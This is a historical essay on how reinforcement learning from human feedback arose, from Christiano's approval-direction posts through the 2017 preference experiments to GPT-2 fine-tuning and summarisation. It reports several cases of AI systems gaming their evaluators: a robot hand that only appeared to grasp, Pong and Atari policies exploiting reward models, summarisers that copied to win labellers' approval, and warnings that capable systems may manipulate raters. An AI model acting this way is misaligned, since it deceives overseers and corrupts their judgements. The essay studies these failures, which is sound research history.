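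In 2014 Christiano also doubted that approval-direction would work with black-box search, in which developers keep whichever system behaves well without understanding how it works. He called the shortage of data on approval "a huge problem" and warned that a system that earned approval in tests might not keep earning it. In a note added by 2016 he withdrew his conclusion, writing that black-box search or gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which neural networks learn, could probably produce approval-directed agents.

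Most accounts date the essay to 2014, and a later reprint gives the date as 1 December. Christiano has since written that his first post on the topic came out in 2015. He may have meant a different post, since approval-direction is a broader idea than RLHF. The essay had appeared by early February 2015, when *Superintelligence 21* quoted it at length, so it came more than two years before the 2017 experiments.

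### From an essay to a training scheme

Around the end of 2014, Christiano did not expect deep learning to lead to human-level AI. In *Recent AI safety work* he called this "highly improbable", but he proposed studying whether such a system could be made safe if one were built. His later posts moved steadily closer to the machine learning of the time.

Many researchers told Christiano that learning people's goals would be easier than learning which actions they approve of. One reason they gave was that data about human behaviour is plentiful, while training on approval needs feedback about individual decisions, which is harder to get. Christiano replied in *Learn policies or goals?* with a thought experiment. Someone who had to earn the approval of aliens could watch them, infer what they value, and help them get it. An AI agent could likewise use inverse reinforcement learning to win approval,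 and drop it wherever it gave results that the overseer would dislike. The agent would need only a little feedback, to confirm hypotheses such as "the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes", and could learn the rest from ordinary observation.

*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a procedure that a programmer could follow, using two learning algorithms, A and B. A proposes every action, and the system carries out 99% of them without review. B reviews the other 1% first and may challenge them. A human operator sees only the proposals that B challenges, and gives A +1 or −1 for the proposal and B +1 or −1 for the decision to challenge it. Both algorithms learn to act as though they will be scored. The operator can consult further AI assistants, which follow the same procedure, except that B reviews all of their proposals.

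Christiano stressed that this was "code we could literally write today", which he considered unusual for a proposal meant to work with very capable systems. He did not expect it to match the best existing methods on most tasks. In the long run, he wanted an approval-directed agent to do any task that developers could otherwise automate, at not much greater cost and without side effects the operator would object to.

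That depended on the hopes that AI systems would be nearly as good at explaining their actions as at choosing them, that people with AI help could judge those explanations, and that the systems would not learn to corrupt the judging. On the last point, Christiano wrote that as systems grow more sophisticated "they may find unintended ways to cause the user to express approval". He had already dropped one safeguard, a slightly less intelligent filter that checked what A and B showed the operator, because A and B might in effect communicate with the filter. He called this a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

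In 2016 he turned the idea of strengthening the agent and overseer together into a scheme called ALBA. A person's feedback trains a first learner. The person and copies of that learner then work as a team, which should judge better than the person alone, to train a more capable learner, and the process repeats. The scheme works only if the team remains trustworthy as it grows.

In the same year, Christiano coined the term "prosaic" AI for a system that would reach general intelligence by scaling up and combining known methods, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. He thought it conceivable that people would build such a system, a considerable change from "highly improbable" two years earlier. He did not think anyone would know how to align it (make it try to do what people want), and building it would not necessarily teach them how. He therefore argued that researchers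 should give this case priority.

### Two papers from June 2016

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two Berkeley colleagues approached the problem through game theory. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward. The reward depends on something that only the person knows, written $\theta$. Together the players try to maximise

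$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The robot starts with only a probability for each value of $\theta$, and has to learn more from what the person does.

Suppose a person wants tea or coffee, and the robot thinks each is equally likely. The right drink earns both of them 10 points and the wrong one earns nothing. If the robot guesses, the pair averages 5. If the person first points at the right drink, which subtracts 1 point for effort, the pair gets 9, so the best joint plan includes some teaching. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes an expert who behaves as if nobody were watching, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such an expert is often a poor teacher.

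The robot wants the person to have the tea, not to have tea itself, and it has a reason to heed correction while it is unsure what the person wants. Unlike RLHF, the game does not require anyone to rate or compare behaviour, but it is general enough to cover many kinds of human signal. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) later argued that all the approaches it surveyed could be recast as versions of the game.

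*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Christiano and three others, was much closer to a plan for experiments. Amodei and Olah were then at Google. The paper sets out five research problems that could already arise in ordinary machine learning, one of which is "scalable oversight". It used the term for getting the most out of a limited budget of human attention. (The term has since come to cover helping people judge work that they could not judge unaided.)

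The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that someone has dropped. A person who examined the robot's work for hours could judge how well it had done, but nobody can do that after every session. The robot has to rely on signs that are quick to check, such as whether the floor looks clean, and these can mislead it.

Amodei and colleagues described a version of reinforcement learning in which the system sees its reward for only a small share of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. They suggested training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions for the remaining attempts. The system could also request scores for the attempts where they would be most useful. They proposed starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with a reward on a random tenth of the attempts, and then moving to Atari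 games. They suggested that a system might work out what earns reward in Space Invaders from a few well-chosen frames of enemy ships blowing up.

The 2016 proposal broadly outlined the experiments that Christiano, Amodei and others published a year later, but it addressed scarce rewards in general and did not depend on people comparing clips.

### Doubts about the approach

Christiano wrote in 2023 that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. This recollection is weak evidence by itself, because by 2023 it reflected well on his judgement. But *Learn policies or goals?* recorded the objection at the time, and Christiano had himself raised the shortage of approval data in 2014. The objection therefore seems to have been real, although his posts cannot show how many people held it.

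Researchers at MIRI had a deeper disagreement with Christiano. They tended to favour AI built on principles that people could analyse mathematically over "messy" systems produced by gradient descent. Others later summarised the institute's position as being that aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible, though its researchers did not all agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected that Christiano was too optimistic about how well approval-based systems would withstand errors. In 2018 he wrote that he could not see any concrete version of Christiano's scheme in which all the parts worked at once.

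*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* makes a more specific complaint about ALBA, that no existing mathematical model of people as reasoners with limited computing power is adequate. Such a model would be needed to show that a team of people and AI systems is more capable than its members and still trustworthy.

However, MIRI's research agenda for machine learning (Taylor et al., 2016) did include human oversight, listing as an open problem how to train systems whose actions an overseer can properly assess. The two camps also had personal links. Nisan Stiennon, whose team at OpenAI applied RLHF to summaries in 2020, had co-written a MIRI note in 2014 on agents that are uncertain which utility function is correct.

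The objection about cost was much easier to test than MIRI's. Anyone with a deep reinforcement learning system and some raters could measure how many judgements it needed. MIRI's doubts were mostly about systems far more capable than any that existed, so success on an Atari game would do little to resolve them.

### Claims that later events can test

Christiano's three posts on approval do not predict that companies would sell chatbots trained on human feedback. The texts from 2014 to 2016 do contain several claims definite enough to check, as a later section does:

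1. **Learned objectives.** Nobody will be able to write out complex human goals in code, so machines will have to learn them. Bostrom and Soares both argued this.
2. **Affordable feedback.** A system can learn what people approve of from judgements on a small share of its behaviour. Christiano argued for this against researchers who thought the feedback would cost too much, and *Concrete Problems* proposed experiments to test it.
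3. **Exploited ratings.** Systems that maximise approval may find actions that people rate highly by mistake, and more capable systems may manipulate the people who rate them.
4. **A ceiling on unaided judgement.** Training on approval cannot reliably take a system beyond what its overseers can recognise as good. To go further, the overseers will need help from AI.
5. **Mild failures.** If the ratings are somewhat wrong or careless, the system will be unhelpful or half-hearted, but not hostile.
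6. **Known methods may be enough.** General AI could come from scaling up and combining existing techniques. Christiano took this possibility seriously in 2016.
7. **Early warning.** Many of the long-term problems of controlling AI may first appear as practical difficulties in getting present-day approval-trained systems to work well, which would let researchers study them before the stakes are high.

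## The 2017 experiment: deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

By 2017 Christiano had argued for more than two years that a system could learn from people's judgements of a small share of its behaviour. Other researchers had told him the feedback would cost too much. That year he started full-time at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory with about 55 staff. His manager was Dario Amodei, who had moved there from Google soon after Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. OpenAI's safety team still consisted of Amodei and Christiano in July, when Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei for the podcast episode *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Their co-authors on the preferences paper were Tom Brown, also at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind.

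Christiano recalled in 2023 that he had considered using simulated feedback, in which a program answers each comparison by a fixed rule. That would have been enough to show that a system can learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei persuaded him that it would be more compelling to use real people from the start. Using real people also gave the project a kind of evidence that several of the earlier preference papers lacked, because they had relied on simulated answers.

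### The reasons they gave at the time

Both companies presented the project as safety research, but the team also had aims that any robotics laboratory would share. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. It had to work for non-experts, scale to large problems and take up little of the user's time. They hoped that learning a task from preferences would eventually be no harder than learning it from a coded reward, so that powerful systems could serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

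Amodei thought the same work was worth doing for both safety and practical reasons. He explained why to Jeff Kaufman, who published notes as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Most AI research, he said, had gone into making predictions and taking actions on problems with simple goals, such as winning at Go. Much less had gone into giving systems complex goals. For the time being, this only limited what learning systems could do. But if prediction and action got far enough ahead of work on goals, people with little practice at specifying goals might have to do so for a very capable system. Amodei wanted safety research to be worthwhile as ordinary machine learning too, because that would tie it to experiments. Kaufman asked why anyone needed to do such work for altruistic reasons if industry wanted it anyway. Amodei answered that its benefits were greater in the long run than in the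 short run, so companies would tend to underinvest in it.

Amodei told Wiblin that many people at OpenAI doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet, and that the paper was partly an attempt to change their minds. Some colleagues were convinced, but others replied that it was machine learning and that they could not see the connection to general AI. Amodei conceded that the project might turn out to be "mostly just ML work", with little to do with safety, and said he would be content with that.

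In the same interview, Amodei gave examples of goals too complicated to write as a reward function, starting with carrying on a conversation and being an effective personal assistant. A month earlier, according to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, he had suggested that the method could be useful for driving, organising events, writing and tech support. These examples are better evidence of foresight than the paper's general remark about extending the reach of machine learning, because they name specific uses, including several that people now have for chatbots. But he offered them only as examples and did not predict that this method would be what made such assistants work, and dialogue researchers had already been training systems on users' ratings for years.

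### Three processes at once

The system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run in parallel:

1. The policy plays the game or controls the simulated robot. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person marks the left clip as better, the right clip as better, a tie, or "can't tell".
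3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The policy starts out acting at random, so the first clips show a robot flailing. As the policy improves, people compare better attempts, and the reward model learns finer distinctions from their choices. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from the untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons then fell as training continued.

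A person judges a whole clip, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the predicted rewards over each clip and used the sums as the scores in the Bradley-Terry rule:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, $o_t$ is what the policy observed at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it took, and $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's output. An Atari clip lasted 25 steps. If the model assigns a reward of 0.1 to each step of one clip and 0.02 to each step of the other, the sums are 2.5 and 0.5, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 88%.

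People compare whole clips of 25 steps, so the network has to learn from many comparisons which steps made a clip better. If people keep preferring clips in which the paddle returns the ball, the predicted reward for those moments rises.

The loss, which later RLHF also uses, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, summed over all comparisons. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the clips' total predicted rewards closer together. The software discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

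People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The formula does not allow for this, since its predictions approach certainty as the gap between the sums grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The predicted probability becomes $0.9\hat{P} + 0.05$, so the 88% in the example drops to 84%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. The adjustment has the most effect on the worst mistakes. If the sums differ by 10 and the rater picks the wrong clip, the penalty is about 3 instead of about 10, so one careless answer distorts the reward model much less.

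The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. The software rescaled the three outputs and averaged them to get the reward. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, it drew ten times as many candidates as it needed, had each network predict which clip a person would prefer, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A pair is worth asking about if the networks put the chance that the left clip is preferred at 90%, 50% and 10%, but probably not if they all put it near 90%. The team called this method a crude approximation and wrote that the software would ideally estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour and colleagues had tried to do in 2012.

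### What the raters had to do

The raters were mostly contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. Their instructions were to compare two clips, "select the one in which better things happen", and judge only what they saw in the clips. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before rating it. An average comparison took them three to five seconds, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

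The researchers removed other clues to the goal so that the policy could learn it only from these answers. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and the speedometer in Enduro. Some robot tasks normally end an attempt when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they removed that rule too.

The instructions for each task were quite exact. For the Walker robot, raters had to prioritize movement to the right and use the height of the robot's central joint to break ties. The researchers knew the "correct" reward in these tests, and the raters conveyed it noisily, so the researchers could measure how much the noise hurt performance. The results are much less informative about tasks on which sensible people disagree about what is good.

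### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues compared agents trained in three ways: on the task's real reward, on the choices of a simulated rater that always picked the clip with more real reward, and on the choices of human raters.

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, swimming and running. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all of them, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons it did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they were clearly better. The researchers had told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped more than a similar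 bonus in the hand-written reward.

The seven Atari games were harder, and people made 5,500 comparisons for each. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so people judged 275,000 steps per game, about half a percent of the 50 million that the policy took. With 3,300 comparisons, simulated answers came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. They came close more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert and never did on Space Invaders and Breakout, though the policy still improved a good deal. Human answers mostly did as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suspected that human answers sometimes did worse because of mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace.

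The clearest failure was Qbert, where the policy trained with human feedback never learned to beat the first level. The learning algorithm was probably not the cause, since simulated answers eventually worked on the same game. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that the system had failed to work at all in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout.

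In Enduro, a driving game, however, the policy trained on the raters' answers did much better than the one trained on the real score. A policy that explores at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the team's algorithm learns little from the score, whereas the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The policy trained on their answers only matched DQN, an older algorithm that can learn Enduro from the score, so the human feedback made up for a weakness in the team's algorithm.

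These comparisons between people and simulated raters call for some caution, because every result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Deep reinforcement learning varies a lot from run to run, so luck may have contributed to the wins on Ant and Enduro, even if the explanations for them are plausible. One author also supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks, for lack of time. The pattern across all fifteen tasks is more reliable than the result on any single task. Matthew Rahtz provided some independent support when he reproduced the OpenAI and DeepMind work, training policies to play Pong from simulated preferences and to keep alongside other cars in Enduro from human ones.

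The team taught three behaviours from scratch, with no existing reward to copy. Keeping alongside other cars took about 1,300 comparisons, and a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800. In the best-known example, the backflip, a one-legged robot called Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time.

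The authors gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and judged the results by watching videos. They wrote that it was unclear how anyone could write a reward function for such behaviours, but OpenAI published one for the backflip in its announcement. That function multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height and a few other quantities. It took two hours to write and produced a flip that worked but was less elegant than the one learned from feedback. The backflip therefore shows that comparing clips can be quicker than writing a reward function and give a better result, but it doesn't show that comparing clips can teach a behaviour for which programmers can't write one.

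### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI also described a failure that the paper leaves out. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched through a camera. The policy instead learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

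Training reinforced whatever the raters approved of, and from their viewing angle they could not tell a grasp from a hand in front of the object. This produced the problem Christiano had described in 2014, in which an overseer gives high ratings to actions for the wrong reasons, even though nothing suggests that the policy had any notion of fooling people. OpenAI concluded more generally that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. The researchers fixed the problem by making the behaviour easier to judge, without changing the learning algorithm. This worked because they knew what a real grasp was and could see that the robot was not performing one.

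### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated answers. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model then sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that scoring one is good. The policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking.

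The simulated rater made no mistakes, so human error cannot explain the rallies. They arose because early comparisons covered only the situations an untrained policy gets into. Once the policy moved beyond those situations, the reward model had to extrapolate, and the policy trained on the resulting predictions. There was no KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved, so the main protection was collecting new comparisons throughout training.

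Other changes had more mixed effects:

- **Asking about random pairs.** Choosing pairs by disagreement did not reliably help, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.
- **Single frames instead of clips.** In the robot tasks, judging single moments worked much less well for the same number of answers. Raters needed some time just to understand what was going on in even a very short clip, so the team used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length.
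- **Scores instead of comparisons.** Learning from exact numerical scores was much worse in the robot tasks, where rewards vary widely in size. In Atari neither was consistently better. People also found it far easier to be consistent when comparing than when scoring.

In a follow-up by the same two companies, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained a policy to imitate an expert player and then improved it with preferences, on nine games. This beat imitation alone on nearly all of them. Without the demonstrations, the policy made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that need a lot of exploration. The team stopped choosing queries by disagreement because it did no better than choosing at random. They also froze finished reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them.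 In three games the predicted reward climbed while the actual score collapsed, because the policy had found loopholes in the reward model and no one was giving feedback to correct them. They found no persistent reward hacking when feedback continued, though they tested this only in Atari games. Human raters did worse than simulated ones on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Some had rewarded signs of exploration, hoping to help, but this trapped the policy in repetitive and pointless behaviour. The later recipe for language models used the same order of training, with imitation first and preferences afterwards.

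### Twenty-five dollars of computing, thirty-six of labour

The objection Christiano had heard most often was about cost, and a footnote in the longer version of the 2017 paper gives a rough estimate. Training on an Atari game took about a day on a machine that rented for some $700 a month, so each run cost about $25. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would save little, since computing already cost almost as much as the human work. They estimated that using a separate reward model had cut the amount of human feedback about a thousandfold.

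Leike and colleagues were less satisfied, writing in DeepMind's announcement that several hundred to several thousand comparisons were still too many for real-world problems. The estimate also depends on how quickly people can judge an Atari clip. If each comparison took five minutes, as it might with a long piece of writing, the same 5,000 would take over 400 hours and cost about $3,000 at the same wage. That would have been a lot for a student project but very little for a company. The experiment was therefore a fairly good answer to the objection for tasks that people can judge quickly. It also made the objection look weaker for slower tasks, but had no bearing on work that people cannot judge at all.

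### What was new, and who noticed

Christiano and colleagues credited their basic approach to the Paris group and their way of asking for preferences to Wilson and colleagues. They presented the scaling up as their own contribution. The Paris group had used its weighted sums on continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom, or on small discrete ones. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and in Atari the reward model worked from the screen image. The Paris group had also asked people to compare entire attempts. The 2017 team used short clips, which helped it collect about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues also distinguished their work from TAMER, which learned from ratings and had been applied to tasks that a policy can learn orders of magnitude faster.

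This account seems fair. The ensemble and the allowance for random errors are sensible engineering, but using the ensemble to choose questions did not reliably help. The paper added evidence that an existing idea worked with real people, and with a manageable amount of human effort, on the hardest problems that reinforcement learning could then handle.

That does not mean only the safety teams would have produced this advance. Christiano and colleagues placed their work in a recent trend of scaling up reward learning with deep networks. Ibarz and colleagues cite two other projects from September 2017, three months after the preferences paper. In one, Warnell and colleagues, including TAMER's co-inventor Peter Stone, used deep networks to extend TAMER to more complex inputs. In the other, Lin and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning from human feedback to 3D environments. Neither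 project used the same method (Warnell and colleagues had no separate reward model for a policy to train on), and both groups may have known of the June paper. Still, given these projects, it is hard to believe that deep reinforcement learning from human feedback would have taken many more years without the safety teams. The combination of comparisons, a reward model and deep reinforcement learning might have taken somewhat longer.

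NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published three anonymous reviews of the paper, and the reviewers disagreed about its merit (NIPS, 2017). One recommended acceptance and predicted "a lot of attention from the community". Another considered the paper a trivial extension of earlier methods that had met no major difficulties. The third found the contribution "rather incremental" and hesitated to accept a paper whose main step was to use a neural network and move to harder tasks. That reviewer was also suspicious of the results in which simulated comparisons outperformed the real reward, and was not satisfied with the team's explanation. All three judged the paper as reinforcement learning research, and none mentioned safety.

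Journalists linked the work to AI safety. The Register led with the hope of making AI safer, and in December Fortune (2017) mentioned the work alongside Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal by extremely harmful means. Rahtz was interested in the technique itself. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), he called it one of the coolest things of the previous year in deep reinforcement learning.

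## Human feedback for language models, inside and outside the safety teams, 2017 to 2021

The 2017 experiment used tasks that a person could judge in a few seconds, but the safety teams worried more about work that people could not judge unaided. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for that problem. All three needed machines that could discuss their work with people, so language was the natural next step. Other groups were already training translation, summarising and dialogue systems on ratings, for their own reasons.

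### Three proposals that needed language

In iterated amplification, which grew out of Christiano's ALBA scheme, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving these to copies of the AI system being trained. The system then learns to produce by itself the answer that the person and the copies reached together, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in May 2018. In this method, two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, and a person decides which made the better case. The systems are trained to win, and the researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending it.

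Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in November 2018. People would first use ordinary reward modelling to train assistants for narrow jobs, such as summarising a novel's plot or checking its grammar. The assistants would then help them judge and train a more capable system that writes whole novels.

These proposals keep the basic structure of the 2017 method but give people more help in judging. Researchers could not test any of them with real people until they had a language system that could learn from human judgements, so for the safety team, RLHF on text was groundwork for these more ambitious methods.

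### A failed prototype and a larger team

Christiano recalled in 2023 that he had planned to finish a version of RLHF with language models in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He judged both estimates to have been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later led the work on OpenAI's first GPT language models, helped him build a prototype using an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. The result did not look promising enough to scale up. Transformers, the kind of network behind GPT and its successors, were just appearing.

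Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He also wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it, using debate. He was more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important area to study. In 2018 he started a larger team to train language models on human feedback. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time. It published its first results in September 2019.

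These details come from memory, but the 2018 proposals show that the interest in language was real at the time. In 2017 the team had the method and a reason to apply it to text, but the prototype failed because the language models were too weak. (Amodei later gave this as a reason for building larger ones.) The failure also matters for the counterfactual, because anyone else with the same idea would have faced the same obstacle.

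### Choosing the happiest continuation

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave both capability and safety reasons for the work. On capability, they argued that a model that only imitates good text does not learn to correct the mistakes it makes when writing by itself, and that automatic scores are poor substitutes for what people want. They thought this especially relevant to dialogue, where the goal is hard to define without the person taking part. The safety reason was that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all depend on communication between people and machines. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) described the safety aim as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". The work therefore counts as safety-motivated, although the research paper gave ordinary engineering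 reasons equal weight.

The team started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In the two simpler tasks, the model received a short excerpt from a book and added 24 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Labellers working for Scale AI saw four continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" one in the other.

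Showing four options made better use of the labellers' time, since they had to read the excerpt only once. The Bradley-Terry rule extends easily to this case. The probability that a person picks option $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

where $x$ is the excerpt, $y_i$ are the four continuations and $r$ is the reward model's score. If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the model predicts that a person will choose the first option about 53% of the time.

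Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no further improvement. One excerpt ended with three characters walking up to a senior constable at a police station. In the original model's continuation, someone asked to speak to an officer, while one of the trained model's continuations began "The constable stood up and smiled as he saw them".

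Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model using an automatic substitute for human judgement, a classifier that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the model trained on people's choices in 77% of cases. But as the team pointed out, the same pool of labellers supplied the training choices and judged the results. A high score therefore showed that a model had learned to please these labellers, which was not necessarily what the researchers wanted it to learn.

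### The penalty for drifting away

A model that cares only about a score for happiness has no reason to keep writing English. When the team removed every restraint in a test with the Amazon classifier, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The restraint was the KL penalty. For a single answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

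where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\rho$ is the original language model. Averaged over many answers, this is the quantity that modern RLHF maximises.

The formula also determines what the best possible policy would look like:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy takes the original model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the original model writes a dull sentence 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The reward model also mistakenly gives a 2 to a piece of gibberish that the original model would write once in a billion tries. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.25, the ideal policy writes the cheerful sentence 86% of the time and almost never writes the gibberish. With $\beta$ at 0.04, it writes the gibberish more than 99%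 of the time. A strong penalty keeps the policy among answers that the original model was reasonably likely to write, so it can't exploit the reward model's rarest mistakes.

For the book excerpts, the software adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the average logarithm at a target of 10 for happiness and 6 for description. At an average of 10, a typical continuation had become about 22,000 times more probable than under the original model, which is only about one and a half times per token over 24 tokens.

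The KL penalty, one of the two main additions to the 2017 method, came from outside the safety teams. Ziegler and colleagues credited it to Natasha Jaques and her co-authors, who had used it in 2017 to train a network to write music under rewards based on music theory, and again in 2019 for dialogue.

### Summaries that copied

Summarising was harder. The team used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts with a short summary by the poster, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). For each of the two sources, people chose the best of four summaries up to 60,000 times. The table gives the share of articles or posts for which labellers preferred the summary from the model trained on 60,000 choices to each alternative.

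| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Summary written by a person | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat those of human writers 96% of the time, a suspiciously high rate for a model from 2019. Ziegler and colleagues found that it had become what they called a "smart copier". It copied 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts whole from the post, and 98% of those in its summaries of news articles whole from the article. It was selective about what it copied, often repeating the opening words of a text but hardly ever doing so when the text began with something uninformative such as "hello".

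The one advantage of copying was accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles. The supervised model, which wrote its own sentences, was accurate on only 8 and 19. It often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made them false.

The labellers' instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copying is also much quicker to check than accuracy, and OpenAI concluded that many labellers were following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". The researchers thought that the human-written summaries were better. As with the robot hand in 2017, training had reinforced errors in human judgement. This time the errors came partly from the instructions and partly from how the labellers worked.

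Agreement rates pointed to the same problem. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

The set-up made such problems hard to catch. As in 2017, the system collected new judgements throughout training, so each answer had to come back within about 30 minutes. Quality control could not keep up, and the team often noticed a drop in quality only after training had finished. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries about 65% of the time to those from a model trained only on judgements of the original GPT-2's output, but the team decided to collect judgements in large batches from then on. Jiwei Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2016, in a study of a simpler dialogue task.

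### The model that optimised for the worst

During the work on happy continuations, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever labellers would rate lowest. This alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural English.

The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had ended. They suggested giving labellers a way to halt a training run that had gone wrong, similar to the Andon cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

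The incident did no harm, but it illustrates why safety researchers were interested in such small systems. If a model has learned in detail what people dislike, one wrong sign is enough to make it produce that reliably.

### Repairing the data

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In September 2020 the team published a second attempt at summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) described the work as "motivated in part by longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". It argued that errors in a news summary are easy to spot and do little damage, but that more powerful systems will probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

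The team now spent much more effort on the people giving feedback:

- **Preparation.** The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then discussed their disagreements with a few labellers and wrote detailed instructions.
- **Training.** New labellers went through paid practice, in which the website sometimes told them at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
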